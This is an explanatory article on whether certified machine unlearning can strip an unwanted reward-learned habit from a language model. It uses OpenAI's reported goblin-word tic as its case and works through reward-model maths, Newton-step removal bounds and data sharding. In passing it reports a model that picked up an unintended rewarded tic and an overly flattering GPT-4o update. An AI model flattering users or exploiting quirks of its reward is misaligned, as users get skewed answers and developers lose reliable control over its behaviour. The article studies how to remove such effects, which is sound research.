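# Can Certified Machine Unlearning Remove an Unwanted Reward Preference from a Trained Model?

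## How a reward preference enters a model, and what removing it could mean

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects chosen training data, without retraining it from scratch. Certified unlearning adds a proof that the changed model is, within stated limits, statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. Researchers built these methods for people who ask a company to delete their records. Developers of language models have a related problem when training rewards a habit nobody wanted, such as flattery or a verbal tic. They would like to remove the habit from the finished model and prove that it is gone. Whether a proof designed for deleted records can show this depends a good deal on how the model acquired the habit.

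### The goblin case

In one well-documented example, the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT assistant started talking about goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) gives the company's account of why. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody at the company found this alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures increased further with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that they were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personalities. Its system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) told the model to act as a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic.

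A playful prompt could explain some of this without any fault in training. So OpenAI examined outputs from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model produces answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature answers higher. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher.

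Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI attributes this to transfer and also describes a feedback loop. The model's own outputs, including the tics, were used in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, and this made the next model more likely to produce them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further searching also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality but still used the words more than GPT-5.4 had.

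All of this is observational. The account includes no training run repeated without the reward, which would show how much the reward did. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled experiment on a much smaller scale. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always included the word "Goblin", each time under one fixed system prompt, and then measured how often the word appeared under that prompt and others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others. After training under a "playful mentor" persona, the gap between the training prompt and the others was about 62 percentage points, so the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt.

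Taken alone, that second result is evidence against simple spillover from Nerdy. But the gap nearly vanished when the model had already gone through a round of goblin training with no system prompt, shrinking from 63.5 points to 4.8 when averaged over three later training prompts. Recycled goblin answers in OpenAI's general fine-tuning data could have had the same effect. The analogy is loose, because Zhao and colleagues taught the word by direct demonstration, while OpenAI's models picked it up from a reward. In October 2026, they still cited the April post as the account of the case.

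OpenAI dropped the reward from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Both steps help future models, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI gave it an instruction in Codex, the company's coding tool. Willison (2026) reproduces the wording: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's query. For users who liked the creatures, OpenAI published a command that launches Codex without that instruction. The command would be pointless if the habit were no longer in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does.

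Outside OpenAI's own products, the habit showed up in aggregate usage data but was hard to reproduce by hand. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from late April 2026, quotes Arena, a site that compares models on live user traffic. Arena ran GPT-5.5 with no anti-gremlin instruction and saw the creature words in its usage plot. The post's author then spent about an hour trying to provoke goblins in single-turn chats and mostly failed. Asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin. The author took this as evidence against the idea that human-feedback training had caused the habit, but OpenAI later attributed it to a training reward. Behavioural tests of removal could similarly miss a preference that is still present.

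Filtering removes data, dropping the reward removes a training signal (anything that steers training towards some outputs) from later runs, and the Codex instruction suppresses a behaviour. None of these fixes took the reward's past influence out of GPT-5.5's weights. A company can also return to a checkpoint saved before the problem began, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, but it then loses whatever else the model learned in between. Unlearning is supposed to avoid that loss.

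### From comparisons to a policy

Most unwanted preferences enter through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the formulas for this pipeline show where a preference for goblins could enter. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) gives the standard version. The pipeline starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The model generates two responses to a prompt x, and a human annotator picks the better one. This produces a preference comparison, which consists of the prompt x, the winning response y_w and the losing response y_l.

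A second model, the reward model r, learns from many such comparisons to give any response a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which says that the annotator prefers y_w with probability

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison it minimises the loss

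−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If both responses score the same, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the winner scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the loser scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, and training makes a large correction to the model.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, and the record doesn't include why the annotator preferred one answer. Suppose annotators like playful answers, and playful answers happen to contain more goblins. The reward model can then lower its loss by giving the word "goblin" some reward apart from playfulness. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) describes the same problem with length: longer responses tend to win in preference datasets, and models trained on those datasets become needlessly wordy. An unwanted preference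 of this sort can be spread thinly over thousands of comparisons, each an accurate record of what someone liked, so there may be no bad example to identify.

The last stage trains the policy, the language model that the developer will actually deploy. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model π_ref, usually the model from the start of the pipeline. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strong the penalty is.

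This objective has an exact optimum, in which the probability of a response y is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). A small difference in reward can therefore make one response much more frequent than another. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and differ only in that one mentions a goblin, which raises its reward by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the goblin answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it pushes the model in this direction on every prompt where the bonus applies.

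The policy is trained on scores for its own responses, rather than on comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer therefore can't unlearn a comparison by reversing the policy's training record by record, because a comparison relates two responses and the policy outputs only one. Their method first changes the reward model, then fine-tunes the policy against the changed scores. If a developer saves the policy's outputs and trains the next model on them, as OpenAI did, the preference is also present in a dataset of ordinary-looking example answers.

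Developers often combine several reward signals, and not all of them come from comparisons. Some are written standards that another model applies as a grader. OpenAI does not say which kind the Nerdy reward was. If it was a written standard, there would be no set of human choices to delete.

### What the certificate promises

The idea of unlearning started from deletion requests. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of image models trained on Flickr photographs to raise the question of what should happen to a model when someone has pictures it learned from taken down. European privacy law gives deletion requests legal force. The paper also mentions a model harmed by data poisoning, where an attacker plants bad training examples. That case is closer to the goblins, because the data is removed for its effect on the model.

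The forget set F is the training data to be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Ideally, the unlearned model would match one trained from the start on the retain set alone, a standard called retraining equivalence. Retraining from scratch meets this standard, but takes a great deal of compute for a large model. Machine unlearning research aims to meet it, or come close, with less compute.

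Being "near enough" to the retrained model has to mean more than having similar weights, as Guo and colleagues show with a toy linear model. Its training examples are arranged so that each one affects exactly one weight. Weight 7 is non-zero if example 7 was in the training data and exactly zero otherwise. If a removal method shrinks weight 7 to 0.001, the model is almost identical to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weights can tell that example 7 was in the training data.

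Their definition therefore compares probabilities. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so a training algorithm A run on a dataset D yields a distribution over possible models. A removal method M takes the trained model, the data and the forget set, and returns a new model. Guo and colleagues state the condition for one removed example; for a forget set F it reads as follows. M achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

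P(M(A(D), D, F) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖F) ∈ T) + δ

and

P(A(D∖F) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M(A(D), D, F) ∈ T) + δ.

Here D∖F is the dataset without the forget set. For any property a model might have, the chance that the unlearned model has it is at most e^ε times the chance that a model retrained without the forget set has it, plus δ. The same bound holds with the two models swapped. The property can be a behaviour. For example, T could be the set of all models that mention goblins in more than 1% of their answers. If retraining would almost never produce such a model, a strong certificate means that unlearning almost never does either.

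The strength of the guarantee depends on ε, and the scale is easy to misread because ε appears in an exponent. The table uses δ = 0. Its last column is for a hypothetical inspector who initially thinks it equally likely that the model went through removal or never saw the data, and then examines the weights.

| ε | e^ε | A property with a 0.1% chance after retraining has, after unlearning, a chance of at most | The inspector's confidence in either history can reach at most |
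|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148.4 | 14.8% | 99.3% |

At ε = 0.1, the inspector learns almost nothing about the model's past. At ε = 5, the certificate still holds, but the inspector could become nearly certain about that past, and a fault that is rare in retrained models could be common in unlearned ones. The slack δ also matters, because a method that retrains properly 99% of the time and returns the old model unchanged the other 1% would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

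Certified removal is related to differential privacy, a stricter property under which no single record can change the distribution of trained models by more than a factor of e^ε. If training already has that property, certified removal of one record requires no change to the model. However, Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose substantial accuracy. The protection also weakens for groups of records. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each record becomes a much weaker ε = 5 for a group of fifty, and a reward preference could be learned from thousands of comparisons.

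### Two kinds of dependence

The definition requires only that the unlearned model resemble one retrained without the forget set, whether or not that retrained model is any good. A model can depend on an unwanted signal in two ways. It has data dependence if its weights would have been distributed differently without the data. It has behavioural dependence if it still acts as the signal rewarded, whatever data sustain this. A certificate addresses data dependence, but the users who complained about goblins cared about behaviour.

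Certified removal of training data and removal of a preference can each happen without the other. If OpenAI had traced the Nerdy reward to a set of comparisons, made those the forget set, and achieved perfect removal from GPT-5.5, with ε and δ both zero, the recycled answers full of goblins would still be in the retain set. A model retrained on the retain set would learn to imitate those answers, and the unlearned model would match it, so it would still produce goblins even though the certificate was correct. OpenAI could add the recycled answers to the forget set, but it would have to find them first. It searched by word, and most of the mentions of frogs it found turned out to be legitimate.

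Conversely, Codex with its instruction may rarely mention goblins while its weights still carry everything the reward put there. Data can also have effects that counting goblin mentions would miss. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblin answers and then trained it to be sycophantic under a different prompt, the sycophancy spread more widely to other prompts than it would have without the goblin training. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and other prompts fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. A developer who then stopped the goblin mentions would have a model with no visible tic but a changed susceptibility to sycophancy.

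The literature uses "unlearning" for both aims. Barez and colleagues contrast the indistinguishability sought in privacy work with the safety goal of a system that no longer exhibits or retains the behaviour shown in a set of examples. Removing a reward signal's influence is a third aim. It would mean obtaining the model that the same training would have produced if the reward had not favoured goblins. Deleting records achieves this only if those records caused the reward to favour goblins.

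People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about what to do. The most hopeful view is that a learned preference came from training data like everything else in the model, so a developer can find the comparisons responsible and remove them with existing tools and guarantees. Others would rather organise training in advance, with saved checkpoints and separable parts, so that removing a signal later is routine. A third group would test the model's behaviour instead of working through its data history, and would check whether a little further training brings the behaviour back. Barez and colleagues argue that a model's values emerge from its broader knowledge and capabilities, so targeted removal alone cannot reliably change them.

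## The case that a preference can be removed like any other training data

On the hopeful view, the comparisons that produced the goblin preference are an ordinary forget set. A complete proof shows that removing them works for one simple reward model design. It is harder to carry the result over to the policy, the model people talk to.

### Preference learning as logistic regression

Guo and colleagues proved their results for linear models, and part of a typical reward model is linear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design as a language model with a small linear head, which turns the network's final hidden state (the list of numbers it has computed by the end of the text) into one score. Suppose the developer freezes the language model and trains only the head. Every pair of prompt and response then has a fixed feature vector φ(x, y), and its reward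 is

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y),

where the weights w are all that training can change. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so each comparison enters it through a single vector, the feature difference z = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l). The loss for that comparison becomes

−log σ(w · z).

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. Each comparison is one training example with features z, and the outcome to predict is that the recorded winner won. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) also describes reward modelling as binary classification with a logistic regression loss.

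The reduction matters because the logistic loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and adding a penalty on large weights gives it exactly one minimum. Retraining the reward model without the forget set therefore has a single correct result, a specific set of weights that a removal method can aim to match.

The evidence on whether frozen features are realistic for reward models is mixed. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares a linear reward model with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. The linear model picked the preferred reply 66% of the time and GPT-2 62%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-2 dates from 2019, however, so it is a weak baseline. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a linear head on the frozen features of a 2.6-billion-parameter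 model reached only 61.5% on the same kind of data, while a small non-linear network on the same features reached 64.9%.

The linear design is weak on this dataset, but small non-linear alternatives are not much better. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which puts linear heads on frozen image-and-text features, reports that the training comparisons help determine which signals the head picks up. If so, changing the comparisons should change the preference, which supports the case for removal. However, many developers train the whole network, and the proofs do not cover non-convex losses. Even the single hidden layer that *OR Else* (2026) puts on top of a frozen model makes the loss non-convex.

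### The Newton update

For n comparisons, the loss that Guo and colleagues analyse is

L(w) = Σ −log σ(w · z_i) + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Training finds the minimum w*, where the gradient (the vector of slopes) is zero. Now drop comparison n. At w* the gradient of the remaining loss is no longer zero, because one of the terms that balanced the others has gone. It equals −Δ, where

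Δ = λw* + ∇ℓ(w* · z_n).

The second term is the gradient of the removed comparison's own loss, and the first is its share of the penalty.

To reach the new minimum, the developer needs to know how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining loss at w*, gives that rate. If it stayed constant along the way, a single step would land exactly on the new minimum:

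w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

This is a Newton update, and H⁻¹Δ is called the influence function of the removed example. The update removes the example exactly under a squared-error loss, because the curvature is constant. The curvature of the logistic loss varies, so the update leaves a small gradient behind.

Guo and colleagues bound that leftover gradient in a few lines. They scale the features so that every z has length at most 1. They also assume that no single comparison's gradient is longer than C, and that the second derivative of the loss changes at a rate of at most γ. The Hessian is a sum over n − 1 comparisons, so over a step of length ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ it can change by at most γ(n − 1)‖H⁻¹Δ‖. Multiplying this change by the length of the step gives

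leftover ≤ γ(n − 1)‖H⁻¹Δ‖².

The length of Δ is at most 2C, since each of its two terms is at most C. The penalty makes the remaining loss curve by at least λ(n − 1) in every direction, so the step is no longer than 2C/(λ(n − 1)). Substituting this gives their first theorem:

leftover ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

The bound shrinks as the dataset grows, because each comparison then has less influence on the weights. But halving the penalty λ makes the bound four times as large.

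### Why a small leftover still leaks

Even a tiny leftover gradient can reveal a removal, just as the weight of 0.001 does in Guo and colleagues' toy model. An inspector who holds the weights and the retained comparisons can compute the gradient of the remaining loss. This gradient is exactly zero for a retrained model, but for the updated model it is a small vector whose direction depends on the removed comparison.

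The remedy is to add noise during the original training. Before training starts, the developer draws a secret random vector b and adds the term b · w to the loss. Now the inspector's calculation gives −b for a retrained model and u − b for an updated one, where u is the leftover gradient. If b varies much more widely than the length of u, both results are about equally plausible under either history. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate and a leftover of at most g, Guo and colleagues prove (ε, δ)-certified removal when

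σ = c · g/ε, with δ = 1.5 · e^(−c²/2).

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the values they use in their experiments, c is about 4.39.

The retrained model in this guarantee also has noise in its loss, so the certificate doesn't ensure that either model is accurate. The developer also has to add the noise before anyone knows what will need removing. Once σ is fixed, the developer has a total budget of σε/c for leftover gradients, and has to retrain when removals use it up. An ordinary reward model, trained without noise, has a budget of zero.

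### A worked example

Take n = 100,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, with C = 1 and γ = 1/4, the constants that Guo and colleagues give for logistic regression. (The exact maximum rate is nearer 0.096, which would reduce the figures below by a factor of 2.6.) For one comparison,

4 × 0.25 × 1² / (0.01² × 99,999) ≈ 0.1.

The noise this requires has σ ≈ 0.44, which is harmless. The penalty gives the loss a curvature of at least λn = 1,000, so the noise typically changes the score difference between two responses by 0.0004 or less. By comparison, score differences in this model can reach about 12 before the penalty outweighs any gain from fitting the data.

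A preference, however, could come from a thousand comparisons. If the developer removes m of them in one update, Δ can be m times as long, and the leftover depends on the square of the step:

leftover ≤ 4γm²C²/(λ²(n − m)).

For m = 1,000 this is 1,000,000/(0.0001 × 99,000), or about 101,000. The required noise is a million times greater than for one comparison, and the resulting reward model would be almost entirely noise.

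| Removal | Bound on the leftover gradient | Noise σ at ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 | Typical error in a score difference, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 comparison | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 comparisons, one batch | 101,000 | 443,000 | 443 |
| 1,000 comparisons, one at a time | 100 | 440 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 comparisons, one batch, data-dependent bound with evenly spread features | 65 | 280 | 0.28 |

The batch figure reflects how loose the bound is more than how well the removal works. If the developer made no update, the gradient of the remaining loss would have length at most 2mC, or 2,000. The bound after the update is fifty times larger. With these settings, the formula gives a smaller bound than doing nothing only for batches of fewer than about 20 comparisons.

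Removing the comparisons one at a time leaves a much smaller total residual. Because the developer recomputes the Hessian after each removal, the total grows in proportion to the number of removals rather than to its square, and it reaches about 100 after a thousand removals.

Guo and colleagues also derive a bound that uses the actual data. Instead of assuming the worst about every comparison, the developer computes

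γ · ‖X‖ · ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ · ‖XH⁻¹Δ‖,

where X is the matrix of the retained feature differences. The worst-case formula in effect assumes that all of these differences lie along one line. Suppose instead that they are spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions, the width of the frozen model in *OR Else*. The batch bound then falls from 101,000 to about 65. Real features are not so evenly spread, and the true figure would be somewhere in between. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Guo and colleagues found the data-dependent bounds several orders of magnitude below the worst-case ones, and still well above the real leftover.

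The estimate of 65 assumes that all thousand comparisons push the weights in the same direction. That would be too pessimistic for deletion requests from unrelated people, whose effects partly cancel. A goblin forget set may come close to meeting the assumption, because the developer chose comparisons that have something in common. In a related result from the digit experiment, oddly shaped digits were much harder to remove than typical ones.

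The method has worked on features from real networks. In one test, Guo and colleagues trained a linear layer on features from RoBERTa, a language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Removal took 0.07 seconds, while retraining took 61.5 seconds. In another test, with a million images, allowing more than 10,000 removals before retraining was necessary lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Ten thousand images is 1% of the data, the same share as in the worked example.

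They also relax the condition that the features come from data nobody will ask to remove. If the developer trained the feature extractor with differential privacy, the extractor's ε and δ add to those of the linear layer. At a total ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

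### Later proofs, and the cost of simply retraining

More recent theory has dealt with several of these weaknesses. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, point out that worst-case bounds can be too large to use, or even infinite, when a model has about as many weights as training examples. They instead use bounds that hold for nearly all datasets. Under their definition, removing even one example with a single Newton step requires so much noise that the noise damages the model, but two steps are enough. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, show that one step is enough if the noise is Gaussian and the definition of certification is adapted to it.

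Both results are for small forget sets. The number of removals has to grow more slowly than n^(1/3) in the first paper and n^(1/4) in the second. For n = 100,000 comparisons, these are about 46 and 18. They are growth rates rather than cut-offs, but it is not obvious that either result covers removing a thousand comparisons.

*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) presents a method that handles large forget sets better. It repeats the Newton step, recomputing the Hessian each time, until the weights are as close to the new minimum as the developer wants. Only then does it add noise, shaped to fit the geometry of the data. The noise has to cover only the remaining distance to the minimum, and the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the precision. The proof covers logistic regression even when the old and new models are far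 apart, as they might be after a strong preference is removed. The original training needs no noise, so the method could apply to a reward model whose developer never planned for removal.

Yet running Newton steps until they converge is very close to retraining. Each step passes over all the retained data, and the only difference is that the method starts from the old weights instead of from zero. A developer doing that much work might as well retrain and get a perfect result, with ε and δ both zero and no noise. Training a linear layer takes little compute. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) recommends training reward models on stored feature vectors because the work then needs no graphics cards. In Guo and colleagues' film-review test, certified removal was about 870 times faster than retraining, but it saved only one minute.

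Those minutes add up for a company that receives deletion requests every day. But a developer who wants to remove one unwanted preference, once, has little use for the certificate, so the objection seems correct at this stage. It is still compatible with the hopeful view, because if retraining the head is easy, the developer can get a reward model that doesn't depend on the forget set at all, provided the frozen features never depended on it either. The developer would still need to find the right comparisons, which is a separate problem.

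### A forget set chosen after seeing the model

Even perfect retraining can reveal deleted data when someone chooses the forget set by looking at the trained model. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, give a small example in which the "model" is the sum of its records and the dataset is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion; otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. In the first case the sum is −1, the owners of −2 and −1 withdraw, and retraining on the remaining record gives 2. In the second the sum is 1, the owners of 1 and 2 withdraw, and retraining gives −2. Anyone who knows the rule can therefore tell from the new model whether the original dataset contained −1 or 1.

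Removing a preference is nearly always a case of this kind, because developers look for the comparisons that favoured goblins after they notice goblins in the model's output. The leak hardly matters here, since nobody is harmed if outsiders can work out that the old data favoured goblins.

The noise is a more serious problem. The proof for Guo and colleagues' method assumes that the choice of forget set is independent of the secret noise vector b, but the developer chose this forget set because of the behaviour of a model that b had already influenced. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) demonstrates that earlier deletion methods fail in practice when requests depend on a released model in this way, and shows how differential privacy can restore the guarantee. Drawing fresh noise after the developer has settled on the forget set also avoids the problem, at least for the comparison with a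 retrained model. The independence assumption is still common. For example, *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (October 2026) requires deletion requests to be independent of every model released so far.

### A new policy inherits the guarantee

If the developer trains a new policy on a reward model that has a certificate, or on a perfectly retrained one, the guarantee carries over to the policy. When every random choice in policy training is fixed, such as the order of the prompts and the sampling of responses, each reward model leads to one particular policy. For any property a policy might have, such as mentioning goblins in more than 1% of its answers, the reward models that lead to policies with that property form a set. The certificate covers every set of reward models, so the probability of this set differs between the unlearned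 and the retrained reward model by at most the factor e^ε and the slack δ. Averaging over the random choices gives the same bound for the policies.

Pandey and colleagues require that an unlearned model leak nothing "even under arbitrary post-processing". This property extends a guarantee about a small linear layer to a language model of any size trained using that layer, with no assumption about the policy, which can be a deep network with a non-convex loss. It is the best result available for the view that a preference can be removed like any other training data. The developer only has to repeat the reinforcement learning, because pretraining and the first round of imitation came before the preference comparisons.

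The argument requires that the forget set affect the new policy only through the reward model. The guarantee is lost if the developer starts training from the old policy, or if the fine-tuning data include any of the old policy's answers, as OpenAI's did.

A noisy certificate can also do more damage to the policy than to the reward model. At the exact optimum of policy training, the relative odds of two answers depend on the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. With β = 0.1, the error of 0.44 from removing a thousand comparisons one at a time would change those odds by a factor of e^4.4, or about 81. The certificate would remain valid, because a policy based on the retrained reward model would be just as erratic. Exact retraining of the head avoids this problem, which is another reason to prefer it.

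### The policy already in use

Changing the reward model does not change the weights of the policy that users have now, because the developer already trained that policy on the old reward model.

In theory there is a shortcut, because the optimum of policy training has a known form, π ∝ π_ref · e^(r/β). *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) also uses this formula to get from a reward to a policy. Suppose the old reward model gave answers a bonus of 0.5 for mentioning a goblin. At β = 0.1, this multiplies their odds by e^5, or about 148. If the reference model mentioned goblins in one answer out of 1,000, the optimal policy mentions them in about 13% of its answers.

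Since the formula is exact, the developer can run it backwards. Dividing the optimal policy for the new reward by the one for the old reward gives

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) · e^((r_new(x, y) − r_old(x, y))/β).

For goblin answers the last factor is e^(−5), or 1/148, and the odds return to where they started. The developer could get the same result without changing the weights, by generating answers as before and discarding all but one in 148 of those with goblins.

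This works only if the deployed policy is the exact optimum, and real training stops earlier. If training had raised the odds of a goblin 20-fold instead of 148-fold, to about 2% of answers, the correction would still divide the odds by 148. That would leave goblins in one answer out of 7,400, far fewer than in the reference model. A policy without the preference would have mentioned goblins more often, so the correction would introduce a bias against them.

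The formula also can't account for spillover. On a prompt where the reward gave no bonus, r_new and r_old are equal, so the correction changes nothing. But OpenAI saw mentions of goblins rise without the Nerdy prompt, although training had applied the reward only with that prompt. According to the formula, that increase should not have happened, and reweighting would not remove it.

### Unlearning the reward, then repairing the policy

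Liu and colleagues use a more practical method to change the deployed policy. They first look for the comparisons that led to a set of bad responses. They then unlearn this forget set by running the reward model's training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make each recorded choice less probable rather than more.

Reverse training has no minimum to reach, unlike the Newton update, which moves towards the minimum of the remaining loss and stops there. In a linear reward model, each reverse step subtracts a multiple of (1 − σ(w · z)) · z from the weights. The factor 1 − σ(w · z) is small while the model still scores the recorded choice well above the alternative, and it rises towards 1 as that ranking reverses. The steps therefore get larger as the preference reverses, and a developer who lets them run too long will have a reward model that lowers the reward for mentioning goblins instead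 of leaving it unchanged.

In the second phase, Liu and colleagues fine-tune the existing policy using the altered reward, but only on prompts that had produced bad responses. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its old behaviour on the other prompts.

They tested this on chatbot dialogue and on summaries of forum posts, using models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. In each case they collected responses to 500 prompts and had a separate reward model score them. By a threshold based on human judgement, 24% to 29% of the responses were unsatisfactory. The method traced these to between 836 and 1,073 comparisons, about 2% of the reward model's training data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's answers to new test prompts over those of the model before reinforcement learning. PPO and ReMax are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

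| Task and model | PPO | PPO, then unlearning | ReMax | ReMax, then unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT-1.3B | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, Llama-2-7B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

Every combination shows a gain of 4 to 13 percentage points. The KL penalty was essential. Without it, GPT-4 preferred the repaired policy to the original on 84% to 92% of the prompts that had gone wrong, but on only 32% to 46% of all 500 prompts, because the policy had improved on the bad cases and become worse elsewhere.

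It is less clear how much of the improvement came from unlearning. The repaired policies received extra fine-tuning on prompts where they were known to be weak, and Liu and colleagues do not report what the same fine-tuning would have achieved with the original reward model. Their experiments also measured general quality, and none removed a specific habit and then checked whether it was gone.

The method has no certificate, and it does not aim for retraining equivalence. Liu and colleagues argue against retraining without the offending comparisons partly because retraining is expensive. They also note that a comparison with a bad influence on one prompt may have a good influence on others, and retraining would remove both. In their example, an annotator preferred advice about leggings and high-waisted trousers. That comparison is useful for someone who wants casual clothes, but it also led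 the model to recommend leggings for a job interview.

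## The case for making removal possible before training starts

The methods covered so far start from a finished model, although Guo and colleagues' certificate also required the developer to add noise to the loss before training. Some researchers conclude that removal can be guaranteed only if the developer arranges for it before training starts. The main reason, given by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) in *Machine Unlearning*, is that each update to a deep network during training depends on all the updates before it, so one record affects every update that follows. They know of no efficient way to calculate that effect afterwards and subtract it.

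A developer can instead limit in advance how far an effect can spread through the model, for example by splitting up the data, capping each record's influence, saving checkpoints, or giving a signal its own parameters. Each method works well for some kinds of removal. How well they remove a reward preference depends a lot on how much the developer knew beforehand about what might need removing.

### Splitting the data into shards

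Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), divides the training data at random into S shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between them. The system makes predictions by taking a majority vote of all S models or averaging their outputs. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it. The other models were not trained on the record, so the result has exactly the distribution that training without it would have produced, with ε and δ both zero. This guarantee holds for networks of any depth because it requires no assumption about the loss.

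Slicing reduces retraining further by training each model on its shard in stages. The developer saves the weights before adding each new slice of data, so retraining can start from the last save before the removed record was added. For a single removal, slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average, while using 20 shards makes it 20 times faster.

The advantage of sharding disappears quickly as the forget set grows. With 20 shards, each shard has a 95% chance of not containing a particular comparison, but only a 0.95^100 ≈ 0.6% chance of containing none of 100 scattered comparisons. The 100 comparisons are therefore spread across an average of 20 × (1 − 0.95^100) ≈ 19.9 shards.

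| Comparisons to remove | Shards touched, out of 20 | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 100% |

Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at about three removals per shard, which is 60 here. Beyond that, the developer has to retrain nearly everything. The limit was acceptable for their purpose, since they cite evidence that deletion requests in practice concern around one record in a million. Removing a preference learned from a thousand comparisons would far exceed it.

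Sharding also reduces accuracy, since each model learns from less data. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, retraining after 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19 percentage points. The loss was much smaller when training started from a model pretrained on other data. In that case, with ten shards, ordinary accuracy on a smaller image task fell by about 4 points. A reward model built on a pretrained language model is closer to the pretrained case. Sharding the policy would be much less practical, because the developer would have to run 20 language models to produce each answer.

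The exact guarantee also assumes that nobody chose the forget set by looking at the models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* extends sharding to deletion requests that depend on the models, if the developer draws the shards independently of one another.

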